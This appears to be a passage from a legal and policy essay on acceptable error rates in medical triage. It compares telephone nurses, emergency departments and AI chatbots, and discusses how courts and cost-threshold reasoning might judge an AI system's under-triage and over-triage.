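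They also listened to some of the calls. In one case, a man rang three times about his 75-year-old wife's abdominal pain, and she turned out to be having a heart attack. The third call scored 95% on a scale of communication skills. A nurse can be careful and courteous and still miss the diagnosis, and in a lawsuit an expert would have to say whether a competent nurse would have caught it.

### Which callers are in the denominator?

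The measured error rate of England's NHS 111 line depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Call handlers without clinical training answer each call using a computer script and pass about half of callers to a clinician, usually a nurse, who rings back and makes a second triage decision. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 of these second decisions to hospital records. They looked for patients who had been told they could wait more than six hours but who, within a day, were admitted to hospital or went to an emergency department where they were rated very urgent or worse.

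These patients made up 1.7% of all calls. But of the 3,003 people the emergency department put in its two most urgent categories, the clinicians had told 16.4% that they could wait. The percentages differ mainly because most callers are not seriously ill.

Some of these decisions were probably right when the clinicians made them. A feverish child can get much worse overnight, and a parent who then takes the child to hospital may be following the clinician's advice. Most (63%) of the patients who went into hospital after a low rating left within a day.

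The results also suggest that "a competent nurse" is a rather loose standard. Even with the most extreme 5% of clinicians left out, the odds of a low rating before a hospital admission were about 16 times higher for the least cautious clinicians than for the most cautious, though all used the same software. Calls of under five minutes were riskier than calls of ten to fifteen minutes.

The call handlers without clinical training were more cautious. Going by the figures in Sexton and colleagues, they had rated only 5% of those 3,003 patients as able to wait more than six hours. This makes them look better than they were, because the data exclude everyone they sent home without a second call. Their caution also had a drawback. Only a fifth of the people they thought needed care within two hours went on to an emergency department, compared with almost half of those the clinicians rated as equally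 urgent.

### Chest pain by telephone

Two Dutch studies examined cases like that of the man with chest tightness. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* followed up 2,023 people who had called an out-of-hours line with chest pain, pressure or tightness. Of these, 285 had a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition. The researchers thought all 285 should have been seen within an hour, but the triage software rated 27% of them as less urgent. Nurses could overrule the software, often after asking a doctor, and they reduced the share to 14%, or 41 people.

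*Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* calls this triage unsafe, but the nurses put 36 of the 41 in the next category down, which in the Dutch system still means being seen within three hours. Only five of the 285 received advice as relaxed as the man got from his nurse. The same caution meant that two-thirds of the callers with nothing seriously wrong also got a high urgency rating.

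*Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* (Spek, Dobbe and colleagues, 2024) also included breathless callers and reported a worse result. Staff rated 32% of people with life-threatening conditions as low urgency, and the rate was the same before the pandemic and during its first wave. Breathlessness was harder to judge than chest discomfort.

More cautious triage catches more emergencies. In Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, the Dutch chest-pain protocol rated 35 of 36 patients with serious events as urgent, but it also gave that rating to 82.5% of all patients in the analysis. The analysis included only 280 of 1,254 eligible callers, and they were sicker than the rest, so the protocol may perform differently in routine use.

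Triage nurses also make mistakes when they can see the patient. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 American emergency departments, where nurses sort patients into five levels on arrival. About a third of patients were rated either too urgent or not urgent enough, and triage identified only 66% of the critically ill. These patients were already in hospital, where staff could notice if they got worse, but a caller told to stay at home does not have that protection.

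### What this means for comparisons with AI

The table puts the telephone results side by side.

| Callers | What counted as under-triage | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, hospital and ambulance records | No visit offered, ambulance called within two hours, patient admitted | All calls | 0.04% |
| England, hospital records | Told they could wait over six hours, then admitted or rated very urgent | All calls | 1.7% |
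| Denmark, doctors reviewing recordings | Clearly too low in the reviewer's opinion | All calls | 3.7–7.3% |
| England, hospital records | Told they could wait over six hours | Patients the emergency department rated very urgent or worse | 16.4% |
| Netherlands, chest discomfort | Rated as able to wait over an hour | Callers with a life-threatening condition | 14% |
| Netherlands, chest discomfort or breathlessness | Rated as able to wait over an hour | Callers with a life-threatening condition | 32% |
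| Netherlands, actors | Not told to come in that evening | Actors whose script required it | 89% |

The choice of denominator explains much of the spread, but study design also contributes. When an actor plays the patient, the script has one correct answer, fixed in advance, so any other decision counts as a mistake. A doctor reviewing a real call may accept several decisions as reasonable because the case is less clear-cut. Huibers and colleagues add that hindsight can sway reviewers, because a problem that sounded alarming on the telephone often proves minor. They consider studies of real patients the most valid, though actors allow a more objective measurement. Actors following scripts like the Dutch ones also hide the crucial fact on purpose, which real callers do not usually do.

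The vignette tests of chatbots are more like the studies with actors, since researchers choose the cases and mark the answers against a key. Comparing ChatGPT Health's 52% with the 3% of ordinary calls that staff handle unsafely is therefore unfair to the software. The 54% for actors is a closer comparison, but it is unfair to the staff, who had to draw the symptoms out of the caller, whereas the chatbot received them all in one message.

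AI tools also look better when researchers count errors across all their users. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools in use or on trial, reports under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. It suggests that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition of harm. In a fair comparison, the same actors would call a nurse line and consult a chatbot, and the same people would assess both.

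### Error rates that medicine has accepted

Some parts of medicine specify an acceptable error rate, and the best-known example is trauma care. The American College of Surgeons has advised trauma systems to aim for under-triage of no more than 5%, and to accept over-triage of about 25–35% to achieve this. Under-triage here means, roughly, that a badly injured person does not go to a trauma centre or is not treated by its full trauma team.

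Real systems often miss the target by a wide margin. Xiang and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about a third of American adults with major injuries had been under-triaged. A hospital can also appear to meet the target because of how the rate is calculated. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 injured people, 100 of them badly hurt, and calls out its full trauma team for 200, including 80 of the badly hurt. It has missed 20% of the people who needed the team. But a common formula divides the 20 missed patients by the 800 who did not get the team, which gives 2.5%, well within the target.

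*The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) reports that a triage protocol for the line counted as safe if it under-triaged fewer than 15% of calls, a threshold based on expert consensus and earlier reports. Two audits of recorded calls found rates of 10% and 11%. Because the threshold is a share of all calls, it does little to protect the few callers in real danger. If 40 of 1,000 callers needed the emergency department and the line sent all 40 to slower care, its under-triage rate would be 4% and it would still pass.

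Than and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, asked 1,029 emergency doctors in the United States, New Zealand and Australia what rate of missed heart attacks they would accept. According to *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort*, the doctors considered an average rate of 0.1–1% acceptable, with individual answers from 0% to 10%. The Dutch researchers' own figures, 14% and 27%, were much higher, which they call alarming.

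That comparison uses two different denominators. The survey's 1% is a share of all patients with chest pain whom the emergency department had just sent home, while the 14% is a share of only those callers who had a dangerous condition. The nearest Dutch equivalent to the survey's figure is about 6%, the share of callers with a low urgency rating who turned out to have a dangerous condition. That is still well above 1%, but the survey concerned doctors who had examined the patient and could run blood tests, and most of the seriously ill Dutch callers with a low rating were due to be seen within three hours.

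The trauma targets and the Belgian limit help managers decide whether a service needs attention, and the survey measures what doctors think. None of these figures is a legal rule, and no American or English court has held that a patient must lose a malpractice case because the hospital's miss rate was below 5%.

### How a court judges one call

If the man sues over the nurse's advice, he will need an expert witness, and courts can be strict about who qualifies. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Edward Hospital* (2004) that a doctor could not testify about the standard of care for nurses, because nursing is a separate profession with its own training. To compare a chatbot with a professional, a plaintiff would first have to specify the profession.

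The expert describes accepted practice, which may be very different from what most staff do. The Dutch panel thought staff should ask nine to fifteen questions, but the staff asked two or three. The clinic could argue that its nurse did what nurses generally do, but lawyers usually prove customary practice through experts, who tend to describe how they believe a careful colleague works. These experts also know that the caller had a heart attack. Hindsight may make reviewers more lenient about ordinary calls, since most end well, but it may make experts harsher about the calls that reach a court, all of which ended badly.

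English law protects professionals more explicitly. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. An expert who said that two questions were enough to assess a 58-year-old man with new chest tightness would have to explain why.

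Written protocols help jurors when experts disagree about the standard of care. If the clinic's own protocol told nurses to ask whether chest pain had spread to the arm or jaw, and this nurse did not, the man's lawyer will show it to the jury. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost a leg after doctors put it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court let jurors consider the hospital's bylaws and its accrediting body's standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done, but not as conclusive proof.

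A nurse who followed the protocol cannot be sure of winning either. In the Dutch chest-pain study, nurses who overruled the software caught about half of the serious cases it had underrated, and the researchers warned against "blind trust" in it. A plaintiff could argue that a competent nurse would have noticed what the software missed. The nurse would reply that the protocol represents the considered view of her profession, and she would often persuade a jury. But neither side wins automatically, so a protocol carries less legal weight than a safety statute does in a state that recognises negligence per se.

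### What closed claims show

Closed claims, which are insurers' files on finished lawsuits, give some idea of which telephone errors lead to claims. *Patient safety and telephone medicine* (Katz et al., 2008) reviewed 32 such claims from the United States. Most alleged a failure to diagnose, and the patient had died in 44% of them. The reviewers found faulty triage in more than four-fifths of the claims and poor record-keeping in slightly more. Payments averaged about half a million dollars.

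Without good records, a jury can rely only on what the caller and the nurse remember of the call. Nurse lines that record their calls have largely solved this problem. A chatbot's transcript serves the same purpose, and a complete record helps whichever side was right.

Closed claims cannot show how often telephone triage fails, because they leave out the calls that went well, the mistakes that did no harm and the injured people who never sued. They do suggest which errors carry legal risk. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* reports that missed heart attacks and unstable angina are the most common reason for malpractice claims worldwide.

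Both the nurses on an advice line and the company that runs it can be liable. In *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998), a pregnant woman in Pennsylvania rang her health insurer's emergency line about abdominal pain, and its nurses referred her back to her own doctor, who had not recognised that she was in preterm labour. Her son was born very prematurely and died two days later. The trial judge ended her claim against the insurer, but the appeals court revived it, reasoning that an insurer that involves itself in medical decisions must do so "in a medically reasonable manner". The insurer had argued, much as chatbot developers do now, that it did not practise medicine, but it had employed nurses to give the advice.

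### *Darnley v Croydon*: a receptionist's mistake

The UK Supreme Court has held a hospital liable for a statement by a receptionist, who had no clinical role. In May 2010 Michael Darnley went to an emergency department in Croydon, south London, after an attacker hit him on the head. The receptionist told him he would have to wait four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen a patient with a head injury within about half an hour. When he said he felt close to collapse, she replied that staff would treat him as an emergency if he did collapse.

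Darnley left after 19 minutes without telling anyone and went to his mother's house. He collapsed there about an hour after he arrived at the hospital. He had bleeding inside the skull, and by the time surgeons operated he had suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had known a nurse would see him within half an hour, and that he would then have made a nearly full recovery.

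He lost at trial and, by two votes to one, in the Court of Appeal, where one of the majority judges thought patients had to take responsibility for leaving. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour. It held that the hospital owed him a duty of care once it had booked him in, including a duty not to give him misleading information that could foreseeably lead to physical injury. The court compared the receptionist with an averagely competent and well-informed emergency department receptionist, who would have known about the wait for the triage nurse. It did not expect her to judge his injury.

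Darnley's decision to leave did not break the chain of causation, because it was a foreseeable result of what the receptionist had told him. An English court would similarly reject a developer's argument that the user was to blame for staying at home, provided that the developer owed the user a duty of care. *Darnley* does not establish that duty, because the hospital had accepted him as a patient and a chatbot's developer will say that it has no patients.

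Darnley would have won even if he had been the only patient in 10,000 to whom the hospital's receptionists gave a wrong waiting time, because the court did not consider how often they made that mistake.

### No permitted error rate

The law also judges a nurse on the-call in question rather than on her overall record, so a single careless mistake is enough for a patient to sue. A nurse who misses her first heart attack after 20,000 calls has still breached the standard of care if a competent colleague would have sent the patient to hospital. Another nurse may miss three heart attacks in ten, but she is not liable for a particular miss if competent colleagues would have made the same decision. American rules of evidence reinforce this approach. A plaintiff generally cannot use a nurse's past mistakes to prove that she was careless this time, and she cannot use her good record to prove that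 she was careful.

Doctors may be found negligent even when they follow their profession's view of acceptable risk. Barbara Helling, a patient in Washington state, lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors had not tested for until she was 32. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, and most would still defer to the profession. A harmless pressure test is also easier to require than a trip to hospital, which burdens the caller and everyone else in the queue.

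Error rates can matter when a patient sues the organisation for its own carelessness, not only for the nurse's. In the English study, the odds of a serious underestimate were five to seven times higher at one service than at another, though both had similar staff and the same software. In Denmark, *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, by Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, found that staff under-triaged 13.2% of calls about abdominal pain at night, compared with 6.4% at other times. A service that saw such figures in its own audits and did nothing would have trouble defending its staffing or training. The patient would still have to link this failure to the bad advice on his call.

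## What failure rate could count as acceptable?

A court examining a chatbot's design has to decide how many errors of each kind are too many, because one design produces millions of answers and every available design will get some of them wrong. A nurse who misses a heart attack, by contrast, cannot use her good record as a defence.

The acceptable failure rate varies from system to system, because it depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip to hospital, and on how many of the system's users are in danger.

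### Where a rate could enter the law

Juries are most likely to encounter error rates in a design-defect claim. For a triage system, the risk-utility test amounts to comparing how often two designs make each kind of error. The man with chest pain could argue that another feasible design would have missed 5% of emergencies instead of 10%, and would have caught his, without sending too many healthy people to hospital. He would not have to prove that missing 10% is unacceptable in itself.

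A regulator could also make a maximum failure rate a condition of sale. The FDA came close to this with IDx-DR, whose developer set performance targets before the trial. Utah let Doctronic's software advance in stages without any such targets.

Even an official limit would not usually decide a lawsuit. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American cases and found that meeting a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to meet one is rarely enough by itself to lose a case. Some statutes change this by presuming that a product meeting certain standards is not defective, and a few make compliance practically conclusive for a narrow class of products. Without such a statute, a developer that kept within a 5% limit could tell the jury so, and the plaintiff could reply that 5% was too lax or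 that the limit had nothing to do with chest pain.

Developers could be liable for missing one emergency in five even if they all treated that rate as normal. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent.

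Hurwitz and Lu expect juries to learn about AI standards mainly through expert witnesses, and they find judges readier to trust a tested, stable engineering standard than one that looks like advocacy. Most benchmarks for health chatbots are too new to count as tested and stable. A developer's own targets may matter sooner. If a developer aimed to miss fewer than 5% of emergencies but released a version that missed 8%, a plaintiff could use the gap as evidence of carelessness.

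Liability insurers have a financial reason to track how often a system misses a serious condition. The company behind IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for it, and an insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, above a certain miss rate. But a liability insurer pays for missed emergencies and not for needless hospital visits, so it would probably prefer a system that is too cautious for everyone else.

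### When should a system send someone to hospital?

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought threshold reasoning into medicine in 1975. They asked how likely a disease must be for treatment to do more good than harm. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care.

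Suppose a system has asked its questions and puts the probability that the user needs emergency care at *p*. Let *Cu* be the cost of a missed emergency (under-triage) and *Co* the cost of a needless visit (over-triage). Keeping the user at home is a mistake only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is *p* × *Cu*. Sending the user to hospital is a mistake only if there is none, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Co*. The system should send the user when staying at home has the higher expected cost:

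*p* × *Cu* > (1 − *p*) × *Co*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *Co* / (*Co* + *Cu*)

*The threshold model revisited* starts from the value of four outcomes, with and without the disease and with and without treatment. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the threshold as harm divided by harm plus benefit. For triage, the harm is a needless visit and the benefit is the harm that prompt care would prevent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A missed emergency that doctors could not have treated anyway therefore adds little to *Cu*, the weight given to a miss.

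The ratio matters a lot in practice. In the Dutch study of callers with chest discomfort, about 14% had a life-threatening condition. At 99 to 1, a system with no other information about such a caller should send him to hospital. At 5 to 1, the threshold is almost 17%, so it should tell him to wait. A developer could truthfully say that it treats a missed emergency as five times worse than a needless visit, and most people would probably think that cautious until they learned that, without further information, the system would tell callers with chest discomfort to wait.

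Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this framework to reinterpret the ChatGPT Health study. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The cost ratio implied by a model's advice can be inferred from the two answers. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, every model would assign the emergency a higher probability at least 95% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The other model families caught 94–100% of the emergencies and sent 12–28% of the other patients.

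Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from the system's threshold for referral, and less from a failure to recognise illness. They told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making a needless referral. It then caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

That result seems better than their explanation predicts, because moving a threshold should have led to some extra referrals. They acknowledge that the product did worse than the model's own probability estimates allowed, perhaps because it applied no consistent trade-off. Either way, it would help a plaintiff that the safer design consists of a sentence or two of instructions. The defence would answer that the researchers could not test the product itself, whose hidden instructions OpenAI has not published,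 and that their 64 emergencies are variants of two scenarios. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, a competitor.

If a developer doesn't choose a ratio, its model still applies one. When given no ratio, the models Yamin and colleagues tested put moderate to strong weight on avoiding misses, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did first.

Stating a ratio does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Liu and colleagues gave four older open models the records of 768 patients and asked them to predict diabetes, while varying the stated costs of the two errors. They tried three wordings with each model, and the models responded correctly to increases in each cost in only 2 of the 12 combinations. The newer models in the triage experiment mostly did much better, though the Claude models adjusted less than instructed.

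Developers can also weight missed emergencies against other mistakes without noticing what ratio they have set. The system in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) improves itself by maximising a score that gives 85% weight to overall accuracy and 15% to the share of emergencies caught. A missed emergency lowers this score about 1.5 times as much as any other mistake if a third of the test cases are emergencies, but nearly ten times as much if 2% are.

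Medical knowledge alone cannot settle the acceptable ratio of missed cases to false alarms, so somebody has to choose it. Yamin and colleagues argue that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ratios. Researchers have tried to measure these preferences. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, for example, relies on people's intuitive weighing of missed cases against false alarms.

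One public ratio for everyone seems better than asking each user for their own, since users remain free to ignore the advice. A needless visit costs an uninsured man far more than it costs a well-insured one, so his own ratio would be lower. A system that used individual ratios would therefore advise poor people to stay at home with symptoms for which it sent richer people to hospital.

### What does an avoided miss cost?

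Judge Hand also wrote the best-known statement of how negligence law weighs such costs. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and sank while its attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) compared the burden of that precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Omitting a precaution is negligent when *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

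The threshold for sending one user to hospital is based on the same idea. The precaution is the trip, its expected burden is (1 − *p*) × *Co*, and the expected loss without it is *p* × *Cu*. Hand's formula can also compare a whole design with a more cautious one. The burden is then all the extra needless visits that the more cautious design would cause, and the loss is all the emergencies that only the more cautious design would catch.

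Take a hypothetical million consultations, of which 2%, or 20,000, are emergencies. A developer can choose between two designs.

| | Cautious design | Relaxed design |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emergencies missed | 5% | 10% |
| Missed emergencies | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of other users sent to hospital | 30% | 15% |
| Needless visits | 294,000 | 147,000 |

The cautious design avoids 1,000 misses but causes 147,000 more needless visits, or 147 for each miss avoided. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the design that misses 10% of emergencies is better. Applying the 1% threshold leads to the same conclusion, because only 1,000 of the extra 148,000 people the cautious design sends to hospital have an emergency, an average probability of about 0.7%.

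In a lawsuit, the same argument would be about money. Suppose a needless visit costs $1,500 in bills, lost time and crowding, and the average missed emergency causes $200,000 of preventable harm. The extra visits would cost about $220 million and the extra misses $200 million, so the relaxed design narrowly passes Hand's test. It fails if the harm per miss is $250,000, and experts could disagree in good faith about that harm by much more than the $50,000 difference.

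Unlike Hand's barge owner, who would have paid for the attendant himself, a chatbot's developer does not pay for the needless medical visits that overcautious advice causes. That burden falls on patients, health insurers and hospitals. A court that counted only the developer's own burden would find it close to zero and would always require the cautious design.

The result also depends on who uses the system. If 4% of the million users had emergencies instead of 2%, the cautious design would avoid 2,000 misses but cause 144,000 extra visits, or 72 per miss avoided. At a ratio of 99 to 1, that design would be the better choice, even though neither design's error rates had changed. A failure rate that is acceptable for a general chatbot might therefore be too high for one that a hospital offers to patients recovering from heart surgery.

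A developer does not always have to accept more over-triage to reduce under-triage, or the reverse. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that under-triaged 2% of 50 scenarios and over-triaged none. In the same study, two earlier methods using the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, under-triaged 10% and 18% of the scenarios and over-triaged 20% and 24%. Those methods relied on the model's existing knowledge instead of external rules. If results like these hold up in larger tests, a plaintiff could propose a design that reduces both errors, and the argument over 147 visits would not arise.

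Developers may hesitate to write these calculations down. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, after the jury had heard evidence that Ford knew about the danger and put off cheap repairs to save money. A memo accepting 2,000 missed emergencies would look terrible to a jury. But Ford was saving its own money, while a developer that chooses the relaxed design can point to 147,000 people it spared an unnecessary night in hospital. A developer that avoids the calculation still makes the same choice, but has less evidence to defend it.

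### Which alternative should the system have to beat?

Yamin and colleagues' cost ratio helps in choosing between designs, but it does not show whether the best available design is good enough. To judge that, a court or regulator needs something to compare the design with.

| Comparison | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Laypeople recognised 68% of emergencies in written cases | A low bar for something that people trust |
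| Web search | In the British trial, people using their usual sources did about as well as chatbot users | Search results now often include AI answers |
| Triage nurse | Dutch nurses rated 14% of callers with dangerous chest conditions as able to wait over an hour | The rate varies enormously with the method of counting |
| Physician | Danish family doctors set the urgency too low in 7.3% of calls, against 3.7% for nurses with software | In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient and order tests |

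A system should be released only if it does better than people's own judgment, because one that does worse harms its users. But this test is too weak to serve as the standard of care. A system could miss almost a third of emergencies and still pass, while its users believed it was better informed than they were.

Web search is closer to what many users would have done without the AI system, so it is useful evidence of whether the system caused harm. But it is becoming circular as a standard, because search results now include AI answers, so AI advice would be measured partly against other AI advice.

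For advice on urgency, the best comparison is a telephone triage nurse, who, like the AI system, has only the person's words to go on. Using a doctor as the standard instead would not necessarily make it stricter, because the Danish doctors were less cautious on the telephone than the nurses.

The strongest argument against using a nurse as the benchmark is that many people cannot reach one at nine in the evening, so a chatbot somewhat worse than a nurse may still do them good. That is a sound reason for a regulator to allow the chatbot on the market with its miss rate published, but it is less convincing as a defence to a claim that the chatbot's advice was careless. Unless a statute protects volunteers, a doctor at a free clinic generally owes her patients competent care, even if they would otherwise have seen no doctor.

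Nurses' services do not supply a ready-made figure. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* (Vainio, Soininen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that a safe service keeps under-triage to a minimum and over-triage acceptably low, but it did not put a number on either. It also cites a study in which only 66.5% of callers whom telephone staff told to go to an emergency department went. If chatbot users behaved the same way, about 6,400 of the 19,000 people whom the cautious design rightly sends to hospital would not go, which is more than six times the number it misses. A fair comparison with nurses would therefore have to cover whether people follow the advice as well as whether it is right.

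### How many emergencies would a test need?

Suppose a developer tests its system on *n* emergencies and it misses none. If its true miss rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. At this confidence level, it takes about 60 emergencies without a miss to show that the rate is below about 5%, about 300 to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

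A developer would be wise to test a system on more than 300 emergencies. If a test of 300 allows no misses, a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, would fail it 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail good systems.

Many published tests are far too small to show whether a system's failure rate is acceptable. *ALLMTS* reported one error in 50 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7.7% for critical cases and compares it with the 10–15% disagreement between people doing manual triage. But the 7.7% is a single case, apparently out of 13, so the true rate could be over 30%. The patient had a discharge with itching and burning, which doesn't sound critical, so the dataset's label may be wrong.

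The calculation also assumes that the emergencies are independent, meaning that success on one tells you nothing extra about the next. Variants of one case break this assumption. If each scenario has *m* variants, and *ρ* measures how closely their results go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same), then *n* answers are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. ChatGPT Health caught the emergency in all 128 answers about four classic conditions, with 32 answers for each. If those answers were fully independent, they would show a miss rate below about 2.3%. If variants of a scenario always gave the same result, the 128 answers would be worth four, and four successes cannot rule out a miss rate of 50%. The truth lies somewhere in between, probably nearer to four.

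Testing a system on three hundred different emergencies proves little unless the cases resemble the emergencies that users really have, described in roughly the words they use. A set of textbook heart attacks would not show how a system handles strokes, or a man who calls his chest "a bit tight". Developers could build a representative set from the conversations they hold, but they would need users' consent and a way to find out who turned out to be ill.

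### Proposals for a "reasonable algorithm"

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fit error rates into tort law. The most detailed is in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) by Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and of medicine. Abbott starts from the view that a machine's maker is strictly liable for injuries the machine causes, while a human worker who caused the same injuries would be liable only if negligent. This discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Under his proposal, a maker could escape strict liability by proving that its machine is safer on average than a person. The court would then decide whether the machine's act in the particular case would have been negligent if a person had done it, and would ignore how carefully the company had designed the machine.

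If the man with chest pain sued under this rule, the developer would be strictly liable unless it could show that its chatbot makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the people it replaces. If it could show that, the jury would compare the chatbot's answer with what a reasonable person in that role would have said. The man would probably still win, despite the chatbot's better average, if a competent nurse would have asked about his arm and jaw.

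Abbott was thinking mainly of self-driving cars, and the bargain is less attractive to a chatbot's developer. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, so the developer may not face strict liability. If it doesn't, it would be giving up the defence that it designed and tested the system carefully, and getting nothing in return.

In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) noted that scholars had called for a "reasonable algorithm" standard without explaining how to apply it, and proposed a practical version that allows for the differences between human and machine decisions. The idea grew out of Chagal-Feferkorn's earlier observation that when a doctor and an algorithm give the same wrong diagnosis, the law treats the algorithm as a mere tool and judges the two errors under different rules.

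A more recent proposal, *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025), relies most directly on rates. It would treat an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same thing. Diamantis considers a comparison with humans alone too lenient, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. If nurses handled a million emergencies in a year and missed 14%, while AI systems handled three million and missed 8%, the combined rate would be 9.5%. A chatbot that missed 12% would then be negligent, even though it missed a smaller share than the nurses. The standard would tighten automatically as AI improved and spread.

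This test works well for cars because everyone agrees on what a mile is, but triage has no such unit. A developer could lower its rate by counting every conversation about a sore throat, as some telephone services do. The test also seems to be all or nothing. A system just above the combined rate would be treated as negligent even when it missed something no nurse could have caught, while one just below it would escape liability for telling a man with crushing chest pain to go to bed.

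These are academic proposals, and no court or legislature appears to have adopted any of them. Other support for numerical limits comes mainly from medicine, including Riboli-Sasco's review and the trauma surgeons' 5% target. Abbott also mentions minimum safety targets set by government, mainly for cases where the benefits of automation are beyond dispute.

### Objections to judging a system by its error rate

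The most common worry is that a low average failure rate would excuse an obvious mistake. It would under a rule like Diamantis's, but a court could instead use the rate to judge the design and still examine the individual answer, as Abbott suggests. Similarly, Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have no duty to rely on AI, even if it outperforms human doctors on average, unless their institution has endorsed it and they can understand enough about it to make an informed judgment.

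Software also repeats its mistakes. When a tired nurse misjudges an asthma attack, the next nurse may get it right, but a chatbot that misjudges asthma attacks can fail everyone who describes one. The 1,000 misses in the cautious design could be spread across all kinds of emergency, or they could be every asthma attack, if asthma made up a twentieth of the emergencies. The overall failure rate is 5% in both cases, but only the second shows an obvious defect. A sensible standard would therefore set limits for each major condition as well as overall. A developer that finds such a flaw can, however, correct it for everyone at once.

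An average failure rate can hide higher rates for some groups of people, as well as for some diseases. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) lists unevenly distributed injuries among the ways AI strains negligence law. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used a language model trained on emergency departments' past triage decisions to test whether changing only the patient's sex changed the predicted urgency. Even a difference of 1.1% would mean about 110,000 women a year in France getting a less urgent rating than an otherwise identical man. The study measures what a model learned from records, not what nurses did at the bedside, and it does not establish that the difference affects anyone's health.

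Abbott is willing to accept some unevenness. If self-driving cars hit fewer cars overall but more white ones, Abbott would still judge them by the more lenient rule, provided that the collisions with white cars were not especially harmful. That is harder to accept in medicine, because people can choose the colour of their car but not their symptoms, and a woman's heart attack may not feel like a man's. The obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each group, but a developer would then need about 3,000 emergencies to show a miss rate under 1% in each of ten groups.

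A strict limit on misses could also push developers to build systems that send everyone to hospital or refuse to discuss symptoms. The simple answer to the first problem is to limit over-triage too. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* does something similar by rejecting any version with less than 50% accuracy, so that a program cannot succeed by calling every case an emergency. Refusals are harder to deal with, because a developer could keep its published rate low by declining the difficult cases. The test should count a refusal as a miss when the user had an emergency and the system did not tell them to get help. A developer could still withdraw from health advice altogether, and whether that would be a loss depends on what its users would do instead.

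A test applies only to the version tested, and developers often change their models. A computer can rerun 300 cases on each new version overnight. But a developer that keeps using the same cases will tune its system to them, deliberately or not, so an outside body would have to hold fresh cases in reserve. Hurwitz and Lu add that courts will often have to work out which precautions were feasible when the plaintiff was injured. Developers should therefore keep a record of each version and its test results.

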